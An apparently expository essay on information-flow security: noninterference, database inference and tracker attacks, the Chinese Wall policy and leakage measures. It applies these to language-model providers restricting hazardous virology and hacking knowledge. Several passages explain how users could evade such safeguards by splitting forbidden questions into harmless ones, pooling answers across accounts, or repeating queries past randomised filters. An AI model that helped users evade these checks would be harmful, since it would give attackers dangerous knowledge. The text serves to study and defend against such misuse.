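Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2010) introduced the term hyperproperty for a requirement on a system's whole set of runs. "The program never deletes this file" is an ordinary property because each run can be checked on its own. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because checking it requires comparing runs.

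For a deterministic system, a single pair of runs with different public outputs can disprove noninterference, but matching pairs can't prove it unless the tester can try every history. Systems that behave randomly are harder to test because definitions such as separability require certain runs to exist, and a tester who has never seen a run can't conclude that it is impossible.

### Proving it for every pair

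Goguen and Meseguer suggested proving noninterference by induction over a system's commands. The usual form of this is an unwinding proof. The prover chooses which states should count as looking the same to the public, then checks that:

- states that look the same give the public the same output;
- a restricted command leads to a state that looks the same as the one before it;
- a public command takes states that look the same to states that look the same.

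This is enough because the original history and the purged history, run side by side, stay in states that look the same to the public. A restricted command advances only the original and a public command advances both, but the two states still look the same after either one. The public therefore gets the same output at the end of both histories. Most of the work is finding a suitable definition of "looks the same" and checking it against every command.

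In *A Semantic Approach to Secure Information Flow*, Leino and Joshi (1997) ask whether someone who sees a program's public variables at the start and finish can learn anything about the initial values of its restricted ones. A type system checks for this before the program runs by giving every variable a label. It rejects any line that copies a restricted value into a public variable or changes a public variable inside a branch that depends on a restricted value. The second rule catches Denning's implicit flows.

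Type systems are fast, but they reject some harmless programs. Suppose v is restricted and x is public:

```
x := v - v
```

A simple type system rejects this line because v appears in it, although x is always zero. Self-composition is more precise. The checker makes two copies of the program, gives them the same public inputs and different restricted inputs, and tries to prove that their public outputs always agree. This turns a question about two runs of one program into a question about one run of a larger program, which ordinary verification software can handle. Here the checker would find that both copies set x to zero. However, the software has to analyze both copies at once, which quickly becomes difficult for large programs.

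In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld studied the version of noninterference that practical tools such as Jif and FlowCaml enforce. They found that two programs that each satisfy it can form an insecure system when run in parallel.

### When the secret is already in the weights

Purdue University's *Noninterference* lists assumptions behind the 1982 definition, including that the system contains nothing sensitive at the start and that information enters through users' commands. A language model violates the first assumption because its weights contain virology knowledge before any customer uses it. The provider could answer every virology question from the public and still satisfy noninterference between the cohorts, since the answers would be the same if the laboratory had never used the service.

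To make the definition useful, the history has to begin before training. Treat each training document as a command from a user with the same label as the document. Let D∅ be the public documents, and let D_V and D_C be the restricted virology and hacking documents. The purge for the public deletes D_V and D_C, so the condition for every prompt is:

public answer after training on D∅ + D_V + D_C = answer after training on D∅ alone

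The laboratory's comparison model is trained on D∅ + D_V, and the security firm's on D∅ + D_C. The agency doesn't need one, because the purge deletes nothing for it.

A direct test therefore needs another training run for each restricted profile. Roland and colleagues regard the resulting separate models as the gold standard, and a provider that has trained them could serve them to the cohorts directly. The test makes more sense on small models, where researchers can afford both runs and check whether a cheaper method gives similar results.

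Exact equality is also too strict for ordinary training. Deleting any document, even a recipe, changes later weight updates and so slightly changes some answers. Researchers can compare something coarser, such as scores on a virology test, but matching scores do not establish noninterference.

A proof has to rely on how the developer built the model. A type system would reject ordinary training code, because restricted documents help to adjust the same weights that produce the public's answers. An unwinding proof is possible if the developer divides the weights into a public part and a V part, and counts two models as looking the same when their public parts are identical. The three conditions then become:

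- the model uses only the public part to answer the public;
- training on a V document changes only the V part;
- training on a public document changes the public part in a way that does not depend on the V part.

The last condition matters because a V part that is switched on while the model trains on public documents contributes to the model's predictions, and so affects how training adjusts the public part. Restricted material can then influence the answers the public receives, even though no V document adjusted the public weights directly. A developer can avoid this by finishing the public model, freezing its weights and then training a separate add-on with the V documents. The public receives the model without the add-on, which is the same model that would exist if the V documents had never been used.

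Such a proof depends on the labels. If somebody labels a restricted virology paper ∅, the purge leaves it in, and both models learn from it. Even with correct labels, a model might work out restricted virology from public textbooks. Both models would then give the same dangerous answer, and noninterference would still hold. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly left this problem out of their approach, in which somebody may infer unauthorised information from authorised information.

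## Inference, aggregation and the Chinese Wall, 1967 to 2002

People who ran statistical databases met this problem in the 1970s. A statistical database gives out counts, totals and averages about groups of people but keeps each person's record private. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that this is difficult because even a harmless-looking total contains some information about the records behind it, and someone who collects enough totals can deduce an individual's data.

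### Two totals and one salary

An obvious safeguard is to refuse questions about very small groups. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that this almost never works. In their example, a database of 12 university employees answers a question only if it covers at least two people and at most ten. Somebody knows that an employee called Dodd is a female computer science professor, and wants to know her salary. Dodd is the only person who fits that description, so the database refuses to give the total for female computer science professors. But it will answer two broader questions:

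| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 5 | $90,000 |
| All women except computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |
| Difference: Dodd | 1 | $15,000 |

Denning and colleagues call the group in the second row a tracker, because it helps the questioner track Dodd down. It works only against Dodd. A general tracker is a single group that works against everyone, such as the seven men in this database. The questioner asks for the total salary of everyone who is either a man or a female computer science professor, which is $119,000. The total for everyone who is either a woman or a female computer science professor is $90,000. Together, these totals count Dodd twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the total for all 12 employees, $194,000, leaves Dodd's salary, $15,000.

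If C is the forbidden group, T is the general tracker and q is the total for a group, then

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone)

When the smallest permitted group has k people and the database has n, any group with between 2k and n − 2k people is a general tracker. Denning and colleagues showed that almost all databases have one and that a user can probably find one by guessing. Raising k doesn't solve the problem, because the database may still be insecure even when the limit is strict enough to make it useless. They concluded that a database cannot keep records completely secret while giving exact statistics for any group a user chooses. Its owner can give up exactness, for instance, by adding random errors to the answers.

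Information-flow rules would have stopped the attack, but only by keeping all totals from the public. Under Denning's join rule, a total carries the labels of all the salaries in it. Noninterference also forbids releasing totals, since a change in anyone's salary would change every total that includes it. The database exists to publish totals, so the owner deliberately lowers their labels. The labels then can't prevent the attack, because the questioner does the subtraction outside the database. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) criticises access controls that track information flow because they record where information came from but not what the database has already released.

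### Facts that lead to other facts

A multilevel database holds records with different labels, and each user sees only the records their clearance covers. An inference channel lets a user combine permitted facts with outside knowledge to infer a restricted one. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues (1996), in *NCSC Technical Report*, reviewed the subject for the US National Computer Security Center and described three kinds of channel, which differ in how firmly the conclusion follows.

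Suppose the restricted fact is that mutation M helps a virus evade an antibody. The public can learn that M changes the site where the antibody attaches. If the public can also learn that any change at that site stops the antibody from attaching, the two facts prove the restricted one, and the channel is deductive. If no public record contains the second fact but a biologist could reasonably assume it, the channel is abductive. If changes at that site usually, but not always, stop the antibody from attaching, the channel is probabilistic, provided the guess is more likely to be right than the database's owner will accept.

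An inference channel needs only public facts and a person who can reason. It is easy to confuse with a covert channel, which needs something on the restricted side to send a signal, such as the laboratory program that opens and closes a file. Ashby and colleagues point out that an inference channel works even if the restricted fact was never in the database. This is also why noninterference does not detect it.

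Users can reason from much more than the contents of records. Ashby and colleagues list the names of tables and columns, the absence of a record, the disappearance of a record when somebody raises its label, specialist knowledge, common knowledge and common sense. Many researchers adopted a closed-world assumption, in which users reason only from what is in the database. That made the mathematics manageable, but Ashby and colleagues note that a real adversary will use whatever else they know. *The Inference Problem* (Farkas and Jajodia, 2002) surveyed the continuing research more than two decades after the tracker.

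Marks, one of the researchers in the 1996 review, found a way to deal with some outside knowledge without knowing what it is. Suppose a database lists flights whose destinations are public and whose cargoes are secret. If every flight to a certain base carries weapons, a user may know a reason for that and infer the cargo from the destination. If some of those flights carry food instead, no general rule can prove that a flight to the base carries weapons, whatever the user knows. The database's owner can check which is the case by looking through the records, without working out how a user might reason.

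Marks's method works only if the database contains both ends of the chain. A language model has no table listing every public answer and every dangerous conclusion, so the method has nothing to search. Searching for the chains of reasoning directly is also unreliable, because in most useful systems of logic a program can eventually confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of facts, but may search forever if it doesn't follow.

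### When only the collection is secret

Aggregation occurs when items are harmless individually but restricted as a collection. The usual example is an intelligence agency's telephone directory, in which every entry is unclassified but the whole book is secret. Ashby and colleagues ask what the agency is trying to hide. It might be the total number of staff, the size of a particular department or the names of people with special skills. The answer matters because limiting how many entries a person may look up would help hide the total but might not hide the size of a small department.

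Their other examples include reports of faults in a communications network. A report that one circuit is down is of little use to an attacker, but a list of all the failed circuits might show that the network temporarily depends on a single link.

Some aggregation problems have a good solution. For example, an employee's name and a salary figure may each be harmless while the link between them is sensitive, so a designer can store the link in a separate table and restrict access to that table. The telephone directory is harder to protect because no particular entry can be singled out for restriction. In 1996 researchers were still looking for effective ways to enforce this sort of policy, and some considered the policies themselves unsound, but agencies adopt them because their staff need to look up phone numbers.

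The lattice assigns the wrong label to the directory. Every entry is labeled ∅, so the join for the whole book is also ∅, which makes the book public. The owner has to give the collection a separate label, higher than the join of its parts. An attacker who breaks a forbidden virology question into mundane ones exploits the same gap, because a provider that labels answers one at a time has no label for the set.

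### Higher labels and cover stories

The most direct way to close an inference channel is to raise the label of one of the facts in it. If the database's owner restricts the fact that M changes the antibody's site, the public can no longer complete the proof. Ashby and colleagues give several reasons why this often fails. There can be too many possible inferences for anyone to anticipate them all. Some of the facts may already be public, or the law may require the owner to publish them. Raising one label may also open a new channel.

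It also takes information away from people who need it. Ideally the owner would close every known channel and leave as much as possible public. Su proved that finding the best set of labels is NP-complete for one common kind of channel, in which one column of a table determines another, as rank might determine salary. No known method is therefore fast on every large database.

A cover story replaces a restricted fact with something plausible instead of leaving a gap. *Inference and Cover Stories*, a paper from the US National Security Agency's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, gives the example of a plane that officially carries food but actually carries weapons. A cover story can also be a vaguer version of the truth, so that users with a low clearance read "equipment" where others read "electronic equipment".

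The paper describes two ways cover stories fail. In the first, the user already knows enough to tell that the story is false. For example, the database describes a flight as a supply mission, but public tables show who the pilot is, which organisation the pilot belongs to, and that the organisation flies reconnaissance.

In the second, the cover story includes the missing clue. An organisation's real speciality, the Russian language, is confidential, so the public record describes it only as "language". To be useful, the record also includes the organisation's real telephone number. A user can look up that number in the public directory, find the employees who share it, and check their education records to see that they specialise in Russian. The owner therefore needs a cover story for the telephone number as well.

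A model provider could give a vaguer answer or a false one about mutation M. The vaguer answer might be reasonable, but a false one would mislead the biology student as well as the attacker, and either could discover the lie by checking a textbook.

### What a user may read next

All these remedies fix the labels in advance. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a rule that limits what users may read according to what they have already read. The rule comes from finance, where an analyst who has inside information about one company must not advise its competitors. It had legal force in the United Kingdom, where a firm that could show it had complied had a defence against certain criminal charges.

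Brewer and Nash sort files into company datasets, and sort the datasets into conflict-of-interest classes. One class might contain all the banks and another all the oil companies. Let y(o) be the company that file o is about, and x(o) the conflict class of that company. A user may read file r only if, for every file c that the user has already read,

x(c) ≠ x(r) or y(c) = y(r)

An analyst may open a new file only if, for each file they have already read, the new one is about the same company or is in a different conflict class. A new analyst has read nothing, so they can start with any file. Once they open a file on Oil Company A, every other oil company is off limits, but all the banks are still available. Nobody can read about two companies in the same class, so a firm with five competing car makers as clients needs at least five analysts.

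A second rule covers writing. Suppose one analyst reads about Oil Company A and a bank, while another reads about Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first analyst copies Company A's data into the bank's files, the second can read about both oil companies. Brewer and Nash therefore let a user write to a company's files only if the user cannot read any other company's confidential files. Material the firm has disguised so that nobody can identify the company may flow anywhere.

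Now suppose the model provider adds a fifth cohort, university research groups, and decides that each group may use V or C but not both. The two domains form one conflict class. A group that has used neither makes these requests in order:

| Request | Domains used so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| How do vaccines work? | None | Allow |
| An advanced virology question | None | Allow |
| An offensive hacking question | V | Refuse |
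| Another virology question | V | Allow |

If the group had asked the hacking question first, the provider would have allowed it and refused virology questions from then on. No fixed capability profile has this effect, because {V} leaves the group no choice of domain and {V, C} gives it both.

Two groups can defeat the rule if one uses V, the other uses C, and they email each other the answers. Both then have information from both domains, although neither broke the rule and the provider's records are accurate. One group with two accounts could do the same thing.

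Even a group that works alone can end up with both. Brewer and Nash assume that the only relevant information a user has is what they have read on the computer. That is reasonable for a company's confidential plans, which an analyst is unlikely to find elsewhere, but it is a poor assumption for virology. A group of trained virologists that has never asked the model about viruses has a clean record, so it can choose C and combine the model's hacking knowledge with its own knowledge of virology.

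### A person and their sessions

Brewer and Nash argued that the Bell–LaPadula model could not express their Chinese Wall policy. Clearing each analyst for one fixed company per conflict-of-interest class enforces the wall, but analysts can no longer choose the company. Clearing every analyst for all companies restores that choice but lets them read competitors' files. Brewer and Nash also describe a manager who needs one analyst to cover for a sick colleague. The manager can't safely change the analyst's clearance without knowing what the analyst has already read, and the Bell–LaPadula model doesn't record that.

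Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, disagreed. In Sandhu's version, a label lists at most one company from each conflict class. Two labels that name competitors have a join, as a lattice requires, but it is a special top label that no user or program ever receives. For the university groups the lattice is the diamond from the running example, with nobody at the top:

{V} ∨ {C} = a label that no university group can hold

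The choice comes from separating the user from the user's sessions. A new user starts with the label ∅. The label rises as the user reads and never falls, and the computer refuses any request that would take it to the top. At each login, the user chooses a label for the session, up to and including their own. The session's label stays fixed, and its programs obey the ordinary Bell–LaPadula rules.

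Sandhu's separation also fixes a serious practical fault in Brewer and Nash's write rule, which stops an analyst who has read confidential files on two companies from writing anything. Suppose the provider adds N, for nuclear physics, in a separate conflict class, so that a university group may use both V and N. Once the group had read restricted files in both, Brewer and Nash's rule would stop it from saving notes on either. Under Sandhu's rules, a researcher could open a {V} session to write virology notes, an {N} session to write physics notes, and a {V, N} session to write a paper that combines them. A program in the {V} session cannot open the physics files, so it can't copy their contents into the virology notes.

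Brewer and Nash disagree with Sandhu less than it seems. They were right that fixed clearances cannot express the policy, because the system has to record what each user has read. Brewer and Nash kept that record in a table of past accesses, while Sandhu used a label that rises as the user reads. With that label, a lattice and the standard rules can handle everything else, as Sandhu argued. The rising label doesn't bring back the problem shown by System Z, since the labels on files never change.

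A chat service that adopted this design would need a separate memory for each session label. Otherwise, notes the model saved in a {V} session could reappear in a public one. Separating the model's memory would not stop the researcher from remembering both sessions.

Sandhu accepts this because here too the rules restrict programs, and the firm has to trust its consultants, who could telephone each other. Sandhu adds in a footnote that a user who has seen confidential information elsewhere should start with a label that reflects it. Such a label would deal with the virologists who choose C, if the provider knew about them. The provider could ask for their qualifications, but someone who learnt virology from library books may have none.

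### The Nth Country Experiment

The US weapons laboratory at Livermore tested how far people could get in designing a nuclear weapon using only public information. In the early 1960s, American officials worried about how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and called the next one the "Nth country". In spring 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible design. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the US government has released about the project.

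The laboratory denied the physicists all classified information. They could read anything in the open literature and had unclassified help with computing. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing. With this rule the laboratory in effect tried to close an inference channel, because the physicists might have learned from an experienced weapons designer's raised eyebrow that they were on the right track.

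They finished their design in about three years. Nobody built it, but the laboratory put it through a hypothetical test in April 1967. A State Department notice that year described the result as a workable design. James Frank, the experienced designer who edited the project's report, told the physicists that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

This is good evidence that keeping documents in compartments does not keep their contents secret from capable people with a library, but weaker evidence about people in general. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory had selected these three strictly, and they ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Frank also thought that technical understanding was much harder to pass on than a set of blueprints. Building a weapon from a design also requires nuclear material, and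 the National Security Archive considers access to that material the most significant barrier.

The physicists also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos did not. Dividing information into compartments could not have removed this advantage.

The physicists received security clearances at the outset because American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment somebody creates them, even if everything that went into them was public. Denning's join rule would have labelled the design ∅, like its inputs, but the law bases the label on what the information is.

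Decades later, officials reviewing the project's reports for release removed the list of publications the physicists had consulted. All of them were public, but the selection was sensitive because it would show a reader which ones were worth reading. The secret telephone directory is a closely similar case.

A language model can make a similar selection for a user. A model trained only on public documents, all labelled ∅, may still be able to pick out and combine the ones that matter for a restricted virology question. The developer therefore has to label some answers by their content, as the law does with weapon designs, even when all their sources are public.

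### Labels for combinations

A provider can put the directory and the Chinese Wall into one rule. Let H be the set of answers that a principal has already received, and let a be the next answer. The provider releases a only if

label(H ∪ {a}) ⊆ the principal's profile

Here the provider labels each collection of answers as a whole. If that label is always the join of the individual answers' labels, the policy is the ordinary lattice policy. If every collection that mixes V and C gets a top label that no university group holds, the policy is the Chinese Wall. If four mundane answers are each labelled ∅ but are labelled {V} together, a member of the public can receive any three of them but not all four.

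This rule can also express policies that Brewer and Nash's cannot. They put each dataset in exactly one conflict class, so if V conflicts with C, and C conflicts with N, then V must conflict with N too. Their rule also cannot allow any two of three domains while forbidding all three. A provider with three domains can express either policy by listing the eight possible combinations and deciding who may hold each one.

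Combinations of answers are much harder to list. Twenty answers form more than a million possible collections, so a provider would need software to assess each user's history as a whole, and that software could make mistakes. The provider would also have to keep the history. A user who opens a new account starts with an empty H, and users who pool their answers together have a larger H than the provider can see in any one account.

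The rule should also account for what the user already knew. If K is that knowledge, the provider should check label(H ∪ K ∪ {a}), but it cannot list K for even one user. Treating K as empty, as Brewer and Nash do, lets the trained virologist obtain the last missing piece with a single harmless-looking question. If the provider instead assumes that every member of the public knows what a virologist knows, it will also refuse that question to the biology student.

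## From no leakage to measured leakage, 1992 to 2024

Any answer that teaches a biology student about viruses also gives an attacker some information. If the provider labels facts about viruses {V}, strict noninterference requires that answers to the public not depend on them at all.

Ordinary software has the same problem. Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, give the example of a password checker. Rejecting a wrong guess reveals that the password is something else, which violates noninterference. A program that releases a secret document after the buyer pays also violates it.

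Researchers have relaxed the no-leakage rule either by letting restricted information out only through a named gate or by measuring how much gets out and setting a limit.

### A gate in the policy

Declassification is the deliberate, limited release of restricted information. The obvious policy for it permits two flows, from V to a gate and from the gate to the public. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) explains why the 1982 definition of noninterference cannot express this policy. If V must not interfere with the public, the purge deletes every V command, so nothing from V may reach the public, even through the gate. If V may interfere with the public, virology information can bypass the gate.

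Labels can't express a policy with a gate, because permissions in a lattice chain together. If V may flow to the gate and the gate may flow to the public, then V may also flow directly to the public. Rushby proved that labels can express exactly the policies whose permissions chain in this way. A policy with a gate is intransitive, meaning that its permissions don't chain.

Rushby's solution, which builds on earlier work by Haigh and Young, is to change the purge. It deletes a laboratory command only if no gate command comes between it and the public's question. Take this history:

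1. The laboratory uploads note A.
2. The gate reviews the laboratory's notes.
3. The laboratory uploads note B.
4. A member of the public asks a question.

The new purge deletes step 3 and keeps step 1. The public's answer may therefore depend on note A, but it must be the same as if the laboratory had never uploaded note B.

In an ordinary unwinding proof, what the public can see after a command may depend only on what the public could see before it. Rushby makes only one change to this method, which is to let it also depend on what the party giving the command could see. A gate command can then show the public something new, but only something that was visible to the gate. A laboratory command still cannot change the public's view directly. Rushby had a computer check the proof, partly because earlier attempts at such a definition had gone wrong.

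The guarantee covers only the route that information takes. In Rushby's main example, a device must encrypt the body of each message but let the address through unencrypted so that the network can deliver the message. The policy can require everything to pass through the encryption unit or the bypass, but Rushby notes in a footnote that "It is a separate problem to specify what those components must do." So a gate that released every virology answer would satisfy the policy.

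### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sort the rules for declassification by four questions, and Rushby's gate answers only one of them, which is where the release happens. A provider might answer all four:

| Question | Example from ordinary software | Possible rule for a model provider |
|---|---|---|
| What may come out? | At most four digits of a card number per purchase | General facts about antibodies, but not the effects of particular mutations |
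| Who controls the release? | The owner of the data | The provider's safety staff |
| Where does it happen? | In the encryption unit | In a filter that every answer passes through |
| When may it happen? | After the buyer has paid | After a software company has fixed the flaw in question |

A rule that limits what is released can still fail if it doesn't limit who chooses what to release. The card rule limits what each purchase reveals, but an attacker who picks the digits can ask for different ones each time and collect the whole number. Similarly, a user can piece together dangerous information from the answers to mundane virology questions.

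The "what" rules can be stated precisely. Suppose a program may reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even. Then any two odd secrets must produce the same public output, and so must any two even ones. This is noninterference for everything except the permitted fact. To apply this rule to virology, the provider would have to specify which possible versions of the restricted facts should look alike to the public, and nobody knows how to do that.

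These rules can also ignore how hard it is to work something out. A hash is a scrambled value computed from a password and is hard to reverse. If no other password has the same hash, then the hash determines the password, and a rule that permits releasing the hash also permits releasing the password. Sabelfeld and Sands give a program that releases the password in this way and still passes one published definition. Similarly, textbook facts might logically determine a restricted fact that would take a skilled team years to derive. If a model gave the finished answer, it would count as no new information under such a rule.

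### An output classifier as the gate

A provider can treat an output classifier, a filter that blocks answers it flags as dangerous, as Rushby's gate between V and the public. The provider can realistically prove that every answer passes through the classifier, because that depends on the ordinary software around the model.

The provider then has to trust the classifier with the rest, including recognising advanced virology when users are trying to fool it. Researchers on the "who" question have a standard for this called robust declassification, which requires that an attacker who can interfere with a system learn no more than one who only watches. A chat service can hardly meet that standard, since its users choose the questions.

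The classifier also has to detect all the information an answer carries. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that judges that look only for a secret in the text miss secrets that harmless-looking answers carry in other ways, and that more capable models leak more. The classifier must also take earlier answers into account, or it would release the card number four digits at a time.

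### The chance of a right guess

If the gate will sometimes let through more than it should, the provider needs to know how much. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, measures a leak by the attacker's chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try:

leakage in bits = log₂ (chance after seeing the output ÷ chance before)

The chance of guessing the secret in one try after seeing the system's output is an average over all possible outputs, weighted by how likely each one is. Min-entropy is log₂ (1 ÷ chance), and min-entropy leakage is how far it falls after the output is seen.

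Suppose a restricted question has four possible answers, all equally likely. An attacker has a 1/4 chance of guessing right. If the model's reply rules out two wrong answers, that chance doubles to 1/2, so the leakage is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A second reply that identifies the right answer leaks another bit. Zero leakage means the output did not improve the attacker's chance of guessing right.

Most earlier work used Shannon entropy, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to state the secret. Smith showed that this can badly understate the danger. Here are two of Smith's programs, applied to a random 64-bit number:

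| What the program reveals | Shannon leakage | Chance of a right guess afterwards | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole number one time in eight, otherwise almost nothing | 8.2 bits | About 1 in 8 | 61 bits |
| Always the last nine bits | 9 bits | 1 in 36 quadrillion | 9 bits |

The second program leaks slightly more by Shannon's measure, but the first is far more dangerous. A classifier that misses one dangerous answer in eight is like the first program, so a provider that reports an average should choose that average carefully.

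Min-entropy leakage can also give the same score to programs that pose different threats. It assigns 61 bits both to the first program in the table and to a program that always reveals everything except the last three bits. That program is worse if the attacker can try all eight remaining possibilities. The first program in the table is worse if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, because the attacker can wait until the whole number appears. Smith concedes that one number cannot rank all these threats.

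The leakage of one query also doesn't determine exactly how fast a series of queries will leak. Suppose a secret number lies between 1 and 1,024. Asking "is it 300?" leaks 1 bit, because it doubles the chance of a right guess from 1/1,024 to 2/1,024. Asking "is it more than 512?" also leaks 1 bit. After ten questions of the first kind, an attacker's chance is only 11/1,024, or about 1%, whereas ten well-chosen questions of the second kind reveal the number. Adding up the bits gives the worst case, which a provider needs for a guarantee, but the provider may then refuse far more queries than necessary.

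### Budgets that add up

Privacy researchers have a systematic way to do this addition, which goes back to randomised response, a survey method from 1965 that *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) describes. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they have ever used illegal drugs. Each person uses a private random device, such as a spinner, that tells them to give the true answer three times out of four and the false one otherwise. Nobody can be sure whether any individual has used drugs, but the researcher can still estimate the overall share. If 40% say yes, the true share is about 30%.

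In the survey, a "yes" is three times as likely from someone who has used drugs as from someone who hasn't. Differential privacy limits this ratio. A method has a privacy budget of ε if changing the truth about one person makes no answer more than e^ε times as likely. For the survey, ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

If the same person answers again with a fresh spin, the ratios multiply to 9, so the budgets add to 2.2. Someone who first thought the two possibilities equally likely would be 75% sure after one "yes", 90% sure after two and 96% sure after three. A database owner can therefore set a total budget and stop answering when users have used it up. With enough noise, subtracting one salary total from another no longer reveals Dodd's salary.

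The budgets add up like this because each answer uses fresh randomness. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) tested ways for firms to disguise their prices and costs before sending them to a language model. When each of 16 linked queries used a new disguise, an attacker recovered more of the numbers as the queries accumulated. Recovery stayed close to the single-query level when all 16 used the same disguise.

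Differential privacy works well for surveys because the totals stay useful even when every individual answer is uncertain. With dangerous knowledge, users need the individual fact itself. The virologist and the attacker want the same fact about mutation M, so noise that hides it from one will also hide it from the other.

### Harmful knowledge without a harmful answer

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to language models and distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary tries to make the model produce a forbidden text, such as working malware, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants the answer to a forbidden question and will take it from any text. A perfect filter for forbidden texts stops the first attacker, but the second can still learn from permitted ones. In the paper's experiments, an attacker usually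 learned more this way than from a standard attempt to trick the model into a forbidden answer.

They call what the attacker gains impermissible information leakage:

leak = belief after × ln (belief after ÷ belief before)

"Belief" here is the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer to the forbidden question. If four options start out equally likely and the model's answers raise the attacker's belief in the right one from 0.25 to 0.70, then

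leak = 0.70 × ln (0.70 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 0.72 nats

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

Multiplying by the final belief gives little weight to increases that end at a tiny probability. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, but the first counts as 0.02 nats and the second as 1.98. The measure also excludes growing confidence in wrong answers. Someone who becomes certain of a harmless falsehood has changed their mind a great deal, but the provider has no reason to prevent it.

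To turn this into a guarantee, Glukhov and colleagues average the leak over the answers the model might give, then take the worst case over every question an attacker might ask and every starting belief the provider considers possible. If this worst case is at most ε for a single query, then for k queries

total leak ≤ kε + dependence terms

Each answer after the first adds a dependence term, which measures how closely that answer is related to the earlier ones once the forbidden fact is fixed. To see why the bound needs these terms, suppose the model gives a user the result of a coin toss, heads for yes and tails for no, and then tells the same user whether the toss matches the truth about mutation M. Neither answer reveals anything alone, so ε is zero, but together they reveal the truth about M, and the dependence term accounts for the whole leak.

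The terms vanish if the forbidden fact alone determines all the answers, or if the answers are independent once that fact is fixed. Real answers will rarely meet either condition. Two answers about the same protein share many facts besides the forbidden one, so they stay related. A provider would have to estimate the dependence for every possible set of queries, which the bound on single queries was meant to avoid.

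### One answer in ten

Glukhov and colleagues also give a mechanism that meets the bound, based on randomised response. With probability t, the user gets the model's real answer. Otherwise the user gets a blank. If a blank reveals nothing, the expected leak shrinks in proportion to t, so the provider can set

t = ε ÷ (worst leak from a single uncensored answer)

or t = 1 if that is smaller.

Suppose the worst leak is the 0.72 nats from the earlier example, and the provider allows the same amount in total over ten independent queries. Each query is allowed a tenth of that, 0.072 nats, so t = 0.072 ÷ 0.72 = 0.1, and the model can answer only about one time in ten. If blanks are worthless to honest users, the service loses 90% of its value to them.

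Even this gives little protection, because the bound applies only to an average. An attacker who sends the same question ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one real answer, which raises their belief to 0.70. The attacker then has the full 0.72 nats, even though the provider has stayed within the bound.

The formula also applies the same worst case to every input, so a user who asks for a pancake recipe would get a blank nine times out of ten. The provider could exempt cooking, but it would again need a classifier that reliably recognises harmless questions and have to trust the gate.

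A better mechanism might waste fewer answers, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every mechanism satisfying their bound. An honest user can learn at most ε plus two other quantities. The first is how much of the useful knowledge would remain unknown to someone who already had the forbidden answer. The second is how much the model's reply strengthens belief in permitted answers to the forbidden question. If useful and forbidden knowledge are fully entangled, as when a vaccine designer needs exactly the fact that an attacker wants, the first quantity is zero and the designer can learn very little about that fact. If the useful knowledge has little to do with the forbidden fact, the limit is so high that it barely restricts anyone.

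How much useful knowledge a provider must give up therefore depends on how entangled it is with the hazardous knowledge in that subject, which only experiments can show. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) compared ways of suppressing hazardous biology in a language model. The existing methods involved a real trade-off, since settings that removed more of the hazardous knowledge also removed more of the neighbouring virology. But they had not reached the best trade-off available, because the paper's own method kept more useful knowledge at the same level of hazard.

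### What the provider has to know

The guarantee covers only the starting beliefs that the provider has considered. Suppose an answer is seven times as likely if the forbidden fact is true as if it is false. The leak depends on who is reading:

| Belief before | Belief after | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.12 nats |
| 25% | 70% | 0.72 nats |
| 60% | 91% | 0.38 nats |
| 90% | 98% | 0.09 nats |

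The provider could handle this uncertainty by assuming the worst starting belief, about 20%, which gives a leak of 0.74 nats. But the "seven times" figure also depends on the reader. A student who doesn't know the function of the antibody's attachment site learns nothing about evasion from being told that M changes the site, but the same sentence may settle the question for a virologist who lacks only that fact.

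As with rules about collections of answers, the provider has to decide whether to plan for that virologist. If it does, the worst-case leak is very large and t is close to zero. If it doesn't, the guarantee doesn't cover the person most able to do harm.

The provider must also list the forbidden questions and the answers that count as forbidden. This is easy for a multiple-choice test, where both already exist. In practice the list would be incomplete and would not protect the answers to dangerous questions that nobody thought of. A good list would itself be dangerous, for the same reason that officials withheld the Livermore physicists' reading list.

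Someone also has to count the queries against each person's budget, but the provider sees accounts, not people. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) notes that monitoring across queries depends on which accounts the provider can link. Counting is not enough even within one user's history. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that harmless-looking queries still combine into misuse, and that monitoring many queries together only partly prevents it.

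### Attackers who choose their next question

The bound from Glukhov and colleagues assumes that the attacker fixes all k questions in advance, but real users read one answer before asking the next question. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) argue that if no single query leaks more than I bits on average, then N queries leak at most N × I bits, however the attacker chooses them, even in response to earlier answers. A provider could then calculate the smallest number of queries that any attack would need.

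The argument has a gap because Kaneko and Baldwin calculate I from the attacker's starting belief, but a question that reveals little at the start can reveal a great deal later. Suppose there are 4,096 possible secrets, sorted into 16 folders of 256. An attacker may ask which folder holds the secret. They may also name a folder and learn the secret if it is there.

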